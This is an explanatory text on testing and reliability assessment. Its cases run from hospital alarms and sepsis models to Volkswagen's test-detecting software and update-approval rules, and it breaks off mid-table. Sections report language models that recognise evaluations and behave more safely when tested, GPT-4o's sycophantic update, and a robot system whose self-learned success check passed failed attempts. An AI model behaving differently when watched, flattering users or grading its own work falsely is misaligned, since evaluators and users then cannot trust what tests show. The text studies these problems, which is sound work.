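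An assessor with the less detailed log, which doesn't record failure types, needs to do more than choose the least favourable prior. Salako and Muhammad show that, for any one prior, the confidence based on this log is a weighted average of the confidences for each possible combination of failure types, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. They propose calculating the confidence for every possible combination and reporting the lowest. If the log shows two failures, the assessor considers two missed dangers, two unnecessary interventions, and one of each. A hospital would do the same if its log contained two "alarm errors" without specifying whether they were false alarms or missed patients.

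The paper also examines the assumption that each decision is independent of the next. If the assessor doubts this at all, the lowest confidence they can have in the monitor's reliability rises at first as decisions without failure accumulate, but later falls towards zero. A very long run without failure may mean that the monitor is reliable, or that the car has only driven in easy conditions, and the second explanation becomes harder to dismiss as the run gets longer. Similarly, a hospital alarm that has worked perfectly all summer may not have been through a winter with many flu patients.

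These results come from mathematics and invented logs, and Salako and Muhammad assume that someone has classified every decision correctly. Classifying a decision can be difficult when the monitor intervenes, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Unless the method is extended, the calculations apply only to periods without significant software updates or changes in driving conditions.

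### Which failure rates testing can support

The supply of cases limits how much the hospital alarm can be tested, since a computer can score a million records quickly. Suppose a group of hospitals can provide 50 deteriorating patients a day with known outcomes and enough differences between them to count as independent tests. The model must flag all of them.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Time to collect the patients |
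|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 20 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 164 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 164,000 years |

Testing alone can support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 for many systems, and below 1 in 10,000 where the maker has many test cases and can leave the system unchanged while collecting them. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for the British nuclear industry set the same limit, never allowing plant designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it appeared. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise says that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest.

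Some systems have much lower failure rates. Telephone exchanges in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. Engineers knew this from many copies in long use, and could not have shown it by testing one copy before release. A simulation can run a million cases in an afternoon, but the results support a failure rate of 1 in a million only if each kind of case occurs as often in the simulation as in reality.

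Designers can add a control so that no single program has to be that good. For example, if a model fails in 1 of 1,000 cases and the control misses 1 in 1,000 of those failures, the combined failure rate is 1 in a million. Confirming that rate by testing still takes about 3 million cases, because the control has to catch 2,995 of the model's own failures in a row. The design helps only if engineers can establish the control's reliability in some other way, which is easier for a simple rule such as the alarm's fixed threshold than for a nurse's review.

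## Why behaviour under test may differ from behaviour in use

Passing 2,995 tests without a failure supports a claim about the hospital alarm's future patients only if the alarm works on the wards as it did in the test. Even an unchanged alarm can do worse on the wards. The test cases may differ from the patients there, the maker may have fitted the model to the test, or the alarm may behave differently because someone is testing it.

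### The operational profile

Some inputs reach a program much more often than others. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define a program's *operational profile* as a specification of its inputs and their relative frequencies, and advise testers to choose test cases in the same proportions. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, also counts operating conditions as part of the profile. On a hospital ward, these would include how often nurses measure blood pressure and how long the laboratory takes to return results.

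As with the dialysis patients in the earlier example, the alarm's overall miss rate *m* depends on the profile:

*m* = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + …

where each *w* is a group's share of the deteriorating patients and the matching *m* is the model's miss rate in that group. In the invented test on 500 records, the model missed 5 per cent of patients under 80 and 24 per cent of those aged 80 or over. The table applies these two rates to three different mixes of patients.

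| Patients | Under 80 | 80 or over | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test records | 84% | 16% | 8% |
| Surgical ward | 95% | 5% | 6% |
| Geriatric ward | 30% | 70% | 18% |

The model is the same in every row, but on the geriatric ward it flags only 82 per cent of patients, below the 90 per cent its maker requires.

A hospital that knows its own mix of patients can do this calculation before it installs the alarm. However, the test included only 80 older patients, so the alarm's true miss rate for them could plausibly be from 16 to 34 per cent. That puts the geriatric ward's overall rate between about 13 and 25 per cent. The calculation also assumes that older patients on the ward resemble those in the test records. If they tend to have more illnesses at once, this range may be wrong.

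Testers sometimes depart from the profile on purpose. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which favours difficult cases to find faults, from acceptance testing, which imitates the intended use to estimate how often the system will fail. Difficult cases can make a system look worse than it is. Musa and Ackerman describe a project whose testers limited repetitive cases to save time, so they expected the failure rate in operation to be only half the measured rate. Many public benchmarks for language models also consist of deliberately hard tasks, so users cannot tell from a score how often the model will fail at their own work.

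### Clinical models at new hospitals

Epic Systems, a US company that sells hospital records software, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's health system. As with the invented alarm, the model computed a score every 15 minutes. Its AUROC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these (67 per cent). It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of them (12 per cent) involved sepsis. It identified only 183 cases in which a patient with sepsis had not received antibiotics in time.

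Part of the gap between Epic's figure and this one comes from the definition of sepsis rather than from the new patients. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model, like the invented alarm, can do well on that test by detecting what the staff already suspect. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and removed scores from patients whom the model flagged only after a clinician had acted. Singh considers Epic's definition less useful to hospitals and patients, though he does not call the company's analysis wrong.

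Results from several hospitals show more clearly how much a model's performance depends on where it is used. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, collected 22 external validations. In one, covering nine hospitals, the sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 and was lowest at the two hospitals with the most sepsis. The table compares Epic's figures with the external results for five models.

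| What the model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Average in outside studies | Range in outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

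The deterioration model, which does much the same job as the invented alarm, matched Epic's figure on average, but a hospital cannot assume it will get the average result. The lowest result, 0.63, came from a study of 500 patients with COVID-19.

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can fit to their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). The second version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which agreed well with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites.

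The four health systems still needed very different settings. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Michigan had to alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could wait until 37. With Emory's setting, Michigan would have missed more cases. Even with the right setting at each site, 74 to 87 per cent of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

The 60 per cent figure also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model cannot give a reliable score in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases. The hospital still has to treat them, and if they count as missed, the model caught only about 42 per cent of cases.

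Performance can also vary within one health system. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports results from running the second version, unchanged throughout, on 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in and around Boston. When predicting sepsis within the next eight hours, the model had an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

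In one study, the overall AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when researchers counted only scores from before the first order for a lactic acid test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. Wong and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison, using the first order for a lactate test, a culture or antibiotics as the cutoff, and found a drop of no more than 0.03 at any site. The methods differ in detail, but a hospital that wants an early warning has good reason to run this check on its own records.

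### Systems fitted to the test

A test score can also be too high because the test has influenced the system. This happens most directly through *contamination*, when test items, or material that reveals their answers, enter the training data. Suppose 100 of the 500 test records for the hospital alarm were also in its training data. The model flags all 100 of these patients and 88 per cent of the other 400. It scores 452 out of 500, or 90.4 per cent, and passes a requirement that it would fail on new patients.

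Developers can get a similar result without training on the test records. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of the model on the same 500 records, and each version would flag 90 per cent of patients in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 92.5 per cent by luck. On the next 500 patients, it will probably fall back to about 90. In practice, versions of one model share many errors, so the effect is smaller, but it grows with every version the developer tries.

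Language models are especially exposed to contamination because developers train them on huge amounts of text, which may include published test questions. Developers can search for exact copies and delete them. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that this is not enough, because paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data may still give the model hints about the answers.

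Contamination varies between benchmarks, so researchers have to check each one. *BenchMarker* (2026) audits public multiple-choice benchmarks, using a random sample of 1,000 questions from the larger ones. It found low contamination in commonsense benchmarks, such as SocialIQA, among the questions developers can use to check their models. The organisers keep the final test questions private, so contamination there is probably even lower.

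Statistical audits for contamination, meaning training on test items, can be wrong. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models on test items and then tried to detect it. Two of the six detection set-ups failed a check on their false alarm rate, and the researchers excluded them from the main analysis. A developer accused of contamination because of one statistical test may therefore have done nothing wrong.

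### Volkswagen's emissions software

A system can also recognise a test and change its behaviour, as some Volkswagen diesel cars did. In the United States, every new car needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that Volkswagen installed software in about 590,000 diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2016 that detected when an emissions test was under way and turned the full pollution controls on only then.

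Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting three diesel cars with portable emissions-measuring equipment and driving them on motorways, city streets and mountain roads in California (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). Two of the cars also went through the official laboratory cycle. The report's summary does not name the makers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies these two as Volkswagens. The table gives their nitrogen oxide emissions as multiples of the legal limit.

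| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | 0.5 | 15 to 35 |
| Second Volkswagen | 0.4 | 5 to 20 |
| Third car | No laboratory test | 1 or less, but about 10 on mountain roads |

These measurements alone did not prove cheating. The third car also exceeded the limit on mountain roads, and a car without cheating software could show such a gap if the laboratory cycle left out steep hills. The extra pollution from cold engines cannot explain the results, because the researchers made the road measurements with warm engines. The EPA's case against Volkswagen rested on the software, which had one setting for the test and another for the road. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three charges and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

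The software had to both recognise the test and reduce the pollution controls outside it. If it had only recognised the test, the laboratory result would still have been a fair guide to emissions on the road.

### Language models that recognise a test

Many language models can tell at least some of the time that they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7. Researchers showed it transcripts of tests that check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and it often identified them as tests and understood their purpose.

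Signs that a model recognises a test can also be internal. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the numbers each of six models computes while reading a prompt. In every model, the classifier separated test prompts from prompts in ordinary use with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the two kinds of prompt produce different numbers inside the model, but not that the model uses the difference. If people write test prompts in a neater style, for example, the classifier may be detecting the style.

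Nor can testers rely on a model to mention its suspicions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites measurements by the UK's AI Security Institute on two successive Anthropic models:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test without a prompt | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Counting only the unprompted remarks would have made the newer model seem less likely to recognise a test. But the answers given afterwards also have a weakness, because the question may suggest that there was a test.

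Neither row measures a change in behaviour. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 5 per cent of the cases it treats as real and 1 per cent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 45 per cent of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 3.2 per cent (0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 5), while users whose requests it never mistakes for tests will experience a rate of 5 per cent. Recognition does not affect the result if the model behaves the same way in both kinds of case.

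To find out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, researchers have to vary that recognition while keeping the task the same. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues that came close to this. They inserted remarks about being in a test into a model's written reasoning, or removed them, and the rate at which the model took covert actions changed. This is good evidence that such remarks can affect behaviour, but weaker evidence about ordinary tests, where nobody edits the reasoning.

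The same paper cites a 2026 study by Aranguri and Bloom, who found that models that mention a test often behave more safely. Recognising the test may not be the cause, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also be those where the safe choice is most obvious. Another 2026 study, by Deckenbach and colleagues, suggests that models may behave more safely because they learned about evaluations in training, even if they never mention one. If so, a safety test could give too favourable a result even if nobody designed the model to cheat.

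Researchers also study the problem by training models to react to tests in a harmless way. In one case, the model reacts by adding type hints, which are labels in code that state what kind of data a variable holds. Researchers can then look for code that contains these hints even though the model has not mentioned a test. Such models are useful for trying out detection methods, but they cannot show how often ordinary models react to tests.

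### Remedies and their limits

Testing at a hospital that had no part in developing a model can show that the original test cases were unrepresentative. But the sepsis model's performance varied widely among nine hospitals, so one good result elsewhere is a weak guide. Patel and colleagues therefore advise each health system to validate a model on its own patients before using it. This can take a long time, because a hospital where 2 per cent of patients develop sepsis needs about 25,000 patients to collect 500 cases.

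A developer cannot train a model on test questions that nobody outside the testing organisation has seen. However, *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and argues that a private test set deals with only one. Another kind arises during a test run, for example if a system with web access finds the answers online. The benchmark's makers cannot rule this out in advance, and the organisation that publishes the score is the one that can disclose it. None of the documents examined for the paper addressed all five kinds, although the two outside coders often disagreed about how to apply the paper's categories.

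New items do not correct a poor choice of cases either. If the alarm's maker draws another 500 records from the same hospital, the new test will probably include about the same share of patients over 80 as the old one.

Unannounced inspections might have exposed the industrial gel in PIP's breast implants, but they do less against software that can recognise a test from its inputs. A week after accusing Volkswagen of using such software, the EPA announced that it would add screening for it to its checks. Testers of language models can replay real user requests, which should be harder to tell from ordinary use than invented ones. If the model can also open files or send messages, the testers have to make its whole environment convincing.

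The most direct remedy is to measure the system where people use it, as the researchers did with the cars in California. Before relying on a clinical model, a hospital can run it silently, scoring real patients without showing the results to ward staff. Dutta and colleagues tested the sepsis model this way. Hiding the scores kept wrong ones from misleading staff, but it also meant the trial could not show how nurses would respond to alerts.

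Once alerts reach staff, they can influence the outcomes that researchers use to judge the model. A doctor who sees a sepsis alert may order cultures and antibiotics, and the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues used such orders to decide who might have sepsis. The alerts could have made the model look more accurate than it was. The researchers found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version went live, which makes a large effect less likely. They would have preferred to run both versions without showing staff the alerts, but the hospitals already depended on them to care for patients.

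## How much test evidence survives a change to the system

Once the maker retrains the hospital alarm's model, a run of 2,995 tests without a failure is evidence only about the old version. But the fixed threshold, the screens and the nurses haven't changed, and repeating every test after every change would be slow and expensive, so the maker needs to know which results it can keep.

A test result still applies after a change to the system if the change left alone everything that could have affected the result. For example, if testers disconnect the model and check that the threshold alarm sounds at 31 breaths a minute, retraining the model cannot alter the result. The model's score of 92 per cent on old records may no longer apply after retraining, because it depends on the model.

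### What different changes leave intact

| Change | What stays the same | Results that still apply | Results to obtain again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns during use | The learning procedure and the parts that do not learn | Tests of the fixed threshold | The model's miss rate, again and again |
| The maker retrains the model every few months | The threshold, the screens and the staff | Tests of the fixed threshold | The model's miss rate, overall and by group, and how many of its new misses the controls catch |
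| A supplier replaces a model inside the product | The maker's own code | Tests of code that runs without the model | Everything that depends on the model's output |
| The hospital alters a setting | The model's score for each patient | The AUROC | Misses, false alarms and the nurses' response |
| The ward changes around a frozen system | The output for any given input | Proofs, and miss rates within groups whose patients are still alike | The overall miss rate |
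| A connected system changes | The alarm's own software | The output for any given input | The miss rate with the inputs that now arrive |

Retraining makes the old results out of date, but the tests can be reused. The maker can run the new model on the same 500 records in minutes and repeat the metamorphic tests the same day, but repeating the three-month trial on the wards takes another three months. A mathematical proof covers one network, so it no longer applies when retraining changes the network's numbers, but it stays valid if the hospital moves the same network to another ward.

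Changing a setting often requires less retesting. If the hospital raises the score at which the model sends a message from 0.5 to 0.6, the maker can recount the misses and false alarms from stored scores, without collecting data from new patients. Only the nurses' response needs a new trial, because they may react differently to each message when there are fewer. A small adjustment can still matter. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a retailer that lowers the shortlist cut-off in a program for screening job applicants. The program may now carry different risks, even though the retailer changed no code or training data.

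Giving a language model a new tool changes the system more than adjusting a setting does. If the model that writes the alarm's patient summaries is then allowed to order blood tests, no evaluation run before that change could have shown when it would order them unnecessarily.

Makers can track which test results still hold after a change if they record what each result depends on. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots that improve themselves, recommends keeping a record of each change that lists what changed, which safeguards depend on it, what the testers rechecked and which hazards remain. When a component gets a new version number, every check that depends on that component counts as out of date until someone repeats the check.

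A system change may alter the component that judges the results. Luo and colleagues describe a simulation in which a robot system learned its own program for deciding whether an attempt had succeeded. The program classified 699 later attempts as successful, but 91 per cent of them had failed. A system that can rewrite its own test therefore also needs a separate test outside its control.

### A hospital where one update affects four systems

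It is harder to notice a change in a connected system, because the people responsible for the affected product may not know about it. CERRE gives the example of a hospital that uses four AI systems from four vendors to care for surgical patients:

- System A estimates each patient's risk of death or serious complications before the operation.
- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious with patients whom System A rates as high-risk.
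- System C watches for deterioration on the ward. It alerts early for patients in System A's high-risk class and later for those in the low-risk class, to spare the nurses false alarms.
- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from System C's estimates.

Each system has passed its own assessment. The vendor of System A then recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor declared this kind of update in advance, so the law would probably not require a new assessment. But Systems B and C now receive risk ratings that mean something different from the ones they were tested with.

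Improving System A can make System C worse. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that System A used to overstate the risk of 100 elderly patients a month, and the update moves them to the low-risk class. Ten of the 100 later deteriorate. When System C treated them as high-risk, it caught nine of the ten in time. It alerts later for low-risk patients, so it now catches seven. System C's misses in this group have tripled from one to three, although its software has not changed, and System D may now discharge some of these patients too early.

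System A's vendor could not have found this by testing System A, and System C's vendor could have found it only if someone had told it about the update. The hospital is best placed to check. Before it installs the update, it can run last month's patients through the whole chain with the old ratings and again with the new ones, then look at every patient whose alert came later or disappeared.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

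An update can also pass all its tests and still make the system worse in a way that none of them measured. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered them and endorsed almost anything they wrote, including bad ideas. OpenAI started to restore the previous version on 28 April.

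In its account of the episode, published on 2 May, OpenAI said that before release the new version had done well in automated evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new version while the rest kept the old one. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the scores and the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

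OpenAI thought the problem came from combining several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes reward flattering answers, so this signal may have weakened the influence of the main one, which had limited sycophancy. The A/B test had the same weakness because it measured whether people liked the new version, which flattery can increase.

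People had used earlier versions of GPT-4o for months without complaints on this scale. This was evidence about sycophancy, even though nobody had collected it as a test result. It did not apply to the updated version, and no test replaced it. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy to its release evaluations and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the scores were good.

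### The argument for reusing old evidence

Collecting all the evidence again for a new version is often impractical. Makers instead argue that the old version has a good record and the new one is no worse, so the new one is also good enough. Several industries accept this kind of argument, including under the terms "substantial equivalence" for US medical devices and "globally at least equivalent" in European transport safety.

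The conclusion can be no more certain than the claim that the new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculate how much a small doubt about that claim affects the conclusion. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which gives the lowest confidence obtainable from any prior consistent with the assessor's evidence.

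Their example continues the earlier one about driverless cars. An assessor who started out 90 per cent confident that the cars met a strict target needed 69 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The company then releases a new version of the software. The table shows how much further testing without a failure the new version needs to reach the same confidence. The last column applies the formula to the invented alarm, whose old version needed 830 clean tests.

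| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Driverless cars | Hospital alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | 19 million miles | 240 tests |
| 80% | 170 million miles | 2,190 tests |

If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, the old evidence counts in full. With 1 per cent doubt, the new version needs more than a quarter as much testing as the old one originally did. With 20 per cent doubt, it needs more testing than the old one did. This is because, before testing the old version, the assessor was already 90 per cent confident that it met its target, but has said only that the new version is probably no worse. An assessor who can defend the same 90 per cent confidence for the new version can test it as a new system instead.

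A longer record for the old version can even reduce confidence in the new one. Suppose the old alarm has flagged 50,000 patients without a miss, and the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the new one is no worse. Confidence that the new alarm misses fewer than 1 patient in 1,000 could then be as low as 37 per cent. This happens under the least favourable prior, which places the assessor's 1 per cent of doubt on the case in which the old alarm was perfect and the new one is not. An alarm that misses 1 patient in 10,000 would hardly ever achieve such a record, so the record suggests that the old alarm was practically perfect, which makes this case more likely.

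### A worked case from 2026

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) write in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* that assessors often either reuse all the old evidence after a change or discard it. Their method gives the old evidence partial weight and, unlike the 2020 calculation, also directly uses the assessor's beliefs about the new situation. They apply it to a car whose software stays the same while winter turns to summer, and leave software updates to later work.

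In their example, the assessor starts with three beliefs:

- With 80 per cent confidence, the car fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios in winter.
- With 80 per cent confidence, the same is true in summer.
- With 90 per cent confidence, the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. This rests on the finding that difficult scenarios make up 9 per cent of driving in summer and 14 per cent in winter.

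The car then completes 1,000 winter scenarios and 200 summer scenarios without a failure. The assessor wants to know whether it fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. The least favourable prior is easiest to follow as a group of 1,000 imaginary cars:

| How often the cars fail | Cars before the test | Cars without a failure after it |
|---|---|---|
| In 1 of 10,000 scenarios in both seasons | 700 | 621 |
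| In every winter scenario, but only 1 of 10,000 in summer | 100 | 0 |
| In slightly more than 1 of 1,000 scenarios in both seasons | 100 | 30 |
| Never in winter, but in slightly more than 1 of 1,000 scenarios in summer | 100 | 82 |

This group fits all three beliefs. In each season 800 cars meet the stricter limit, and 900 cars are no worse in summer than in winter. Of the 733 cars that remain after the test, 621 (85 per cent) are safe enough in summer. With the 200 summer scenarios alone, the figure would be 83 per cent. The 1,000 winter scenarios therefore add two percentage points, about as much as 160 more summer scenarios would.

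The paper reports higher figures, about 90 per cent with the winter evidence and 84 per cent without it. These cannot be the lowest possible values, because the group in the table meets every condition the paper states and produces lower values.

Most of the remaining doubt comes from the cars that never fail in winter, because no amount of winter driving can produce evidence against them. Similarly, testing the old version of the software cannot reveal a fault that an update introduces.

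### Why a record of improvement is not enough

A maker might cite past improvements as evidence that a new version is no worse, but earlier results cannot show whether the latest update introduced an error. Suppose five updates in a row have lowered the alarm's miss rate, from 10 per cent to 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5. If a programmer then mixes up two units of measurement in the training data for the sixth, its miss rate could be 15 per cent instead of the roughly 4 per cent that the trend suggests.

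Zhao and colleagues object to forecasts based on *disengagements*, occasions when a human safety driver takes over from a driverless car during a road test. Disengagements per mile have tended to fall as the software has developed, and statistical models can predict the trend quite accurately. But the rate can fall overall even if some updates made the car worse. The assessor needs to know about the latest version, and the forecast will not reflect a fault in that version until the car fails.

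Disengagements also depend on the driver. As a car improves, its driver may pay less attention and step in less often, even when stepping in is necessary. Zhao and colleagues consider trends in disengagements useful for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe. A trend could support a safety claim if someone showed that the way the system learns makes every update an improvement. They know of no such argument and suspect that proving this may be impossible.

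The maker can get better evidence by running both versions on the same cases, including a collection of past failures, before releasing the new one. An improved total score can hide new errors. Suppose the old model misses 40 of 500 patients and the new one misses 30, but 12 of those 30 are patients whom the old model flagged. If those 12 all have kidney disease, for example, the hospital needs to know before it switches. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend checking each task separately as well as the overall result.

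Their review also reports simulations of such comparisons. In one, an AI system repeatedly revised the software around a robot's controller. Accepting every revision made performance decline within a few rounds, but accepting only revisions that beat the current version raised the robot's success rate from 51 to 67 per cent. A rule can also be too strict. In another simulation, a very cautious statistical test rejected every proposed update, while a test better suited to the data accepted 31.6 per cent of them.

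### How repeated updates defeat repeated tests

No test of reasonable size can show that two versions are exactly equal, so testers usually allow a small margin. They accept a new version if the data show that it is at most, say, one percentage point worse than the version in use. Statisticians call this a *non-inferiority test*.

The margin is harmless for one update, but the losses can add up over several. If the alarm flags 92 per cent of deteriorating patients and each update lowers that figure by one percentage point, ten updates bring it down to 82 per cent, and every one of them may pass. Drug researchers call this problem *bio-creep*, and it can occur when each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last one approved. It is more likely with software, because a company can release an update far more easily than a new drug.

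Comparing every update with the original version prevents this decline. A version that flags 90 per cent should then fail because it is two points below the original 92, even if the version just before it flagged 91.

Chance errors add up as well. Suppose a maker proposes 20 harmful updates over several years, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing its test by luck. If the tests are independent, the probability that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, so there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the maker would have to limit the chance of a wrong pass to about 0.25 per cent in each test, which would require more than twice as many patients per test.

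Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated several rules for approving updates from a manufacturer that proposed a new model at every step. The rules required an update to improve either the share of sick patients it detected or the share of healthy patients it cleared, and to be no more than five percentage points worse on the other.

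In one simulation, each proposed model lost 2.5 points on one of the two measures and gained 1.25 on the other. The measure that lost points alternated, so the models slowly got worse on both. In another simulation, the models improved for 15 steps and then alternately worsened and improved. The table gives the share of sick patients that the approved model detected at the end, averaged over 50 runs.

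| Rule | Models slowly get worse | Models improve, then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions, with a limit on errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, comparing each update with the last approved version allowed bio-creep, a gradual decline in performance across approved updates. After about nine updates, the share of sick patients the model detected was 7.3 percentage points lower than with the original. Comparing each update with the original model prevented nearly all of this loss but worked badly in the second simulation. The original model there was poor, so later versions could lose much of what earlier updates had gained and still pass.

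The rule in the bottom row avoided both problems. It compares each proposed model with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest, and rejects the model as soon as one comparison fails. It also sets an error budget that keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 steps below 0.2. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again once the test is old enough. The rule delays improvements, however. In a third simulation, where every proposed model was a large improvement, the models it approved detected 75.3 per cent of sick patients on average over the whole run. Comparison with the last approved version achieved 77.1 per cent, and approving everything achieved 79.0 per cent.

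The budget works only if the models' ranking stays the same over time. In another simulation, Feng and colleagues let the models' accuracy rise and fall, so that a model that was worse on average sometimes looked better, and the rule approved such models at those times. By the end, the approved model detected 63.3 per cent of sick patients, while the original would have detected 77.3 per cent. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for rules that still limit errors when the patients change.

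Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their rules cannot limit errors indefinitely without holding back many good updates. For makers who want to limit errors and still release good updates, they suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

### Using the same test set again

All these rules assume that each comparison uses fresh data. Feng and colleagues test every proposed model on patients who arrive after the manufacturer has proposed it, so the manufacturer cannot have fitted the model to them, but collecting enough patients takes time. Suppose two versions of the alarm disagree about 4 in every 100 deteriorating patients. The manufacturer would need about 2,500 deteriorating patients to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that an equally good new version is less than one percentage point worse. At 50 a day, a group of hospitals would take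 about seven weeks to provide them, so a manufacturer that retrains its model every month would run out of fresh patients.

Testing every version on the same records saves work, but it can inflate the scores. Choosing the best of 20 versions on one test set inflates its score a little, and the effect grows if the developer also uses each score to design the next version. Suppose a developer tests 100 models on the same 500 records, and each model predicts deterioration by tossing a coin. Each is right about half the time, but by luck some score slightly above 50 per cent. If the developer keeps those and takes their majority vote for each patient, the vote will be right for about 60 per cent of the 500 records but only about half of new patients.

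No developer would do this on purpose with a medical product, but a team does the same thing on a smaller scale whenever it keeps the changes that raised the score and drops the others.

Testers can slow the process by revealing less. Feng and colleagues mention two methods for this, both from 2015. In Blum and Hardt's method, designed for public competitions, the organisers announce a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, so developers can't build on small gains that came from luck. Dwork and colleagues' method lets developers consult a hidden test set many times, but adds random noise to the answers and reveals little while the results agree with those on the training data. Both methods make a test set last longer, though not forever, but they don't help if the new version needs information that the old records lack. If the alarm starts to use a new blood test,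 for example, the maker has to find patients who have had that test.

### A proof about systems that keep changing

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that adding test cases after every update is not guaranteed to solve the problem, even in the long run. The preprint is about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can carry out any computation and rewrite its own program, but its argument about testing applies to much simpler systems.

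Number all possible inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. At stage *t*, the testers check every input from 0 to *t*. The version in use at that stage gives the right output for exactly those inputs and a wrong output for all the others:

| Stage | Inputs tested | Test result | Inputs on which the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 100% correct | 2 and above |
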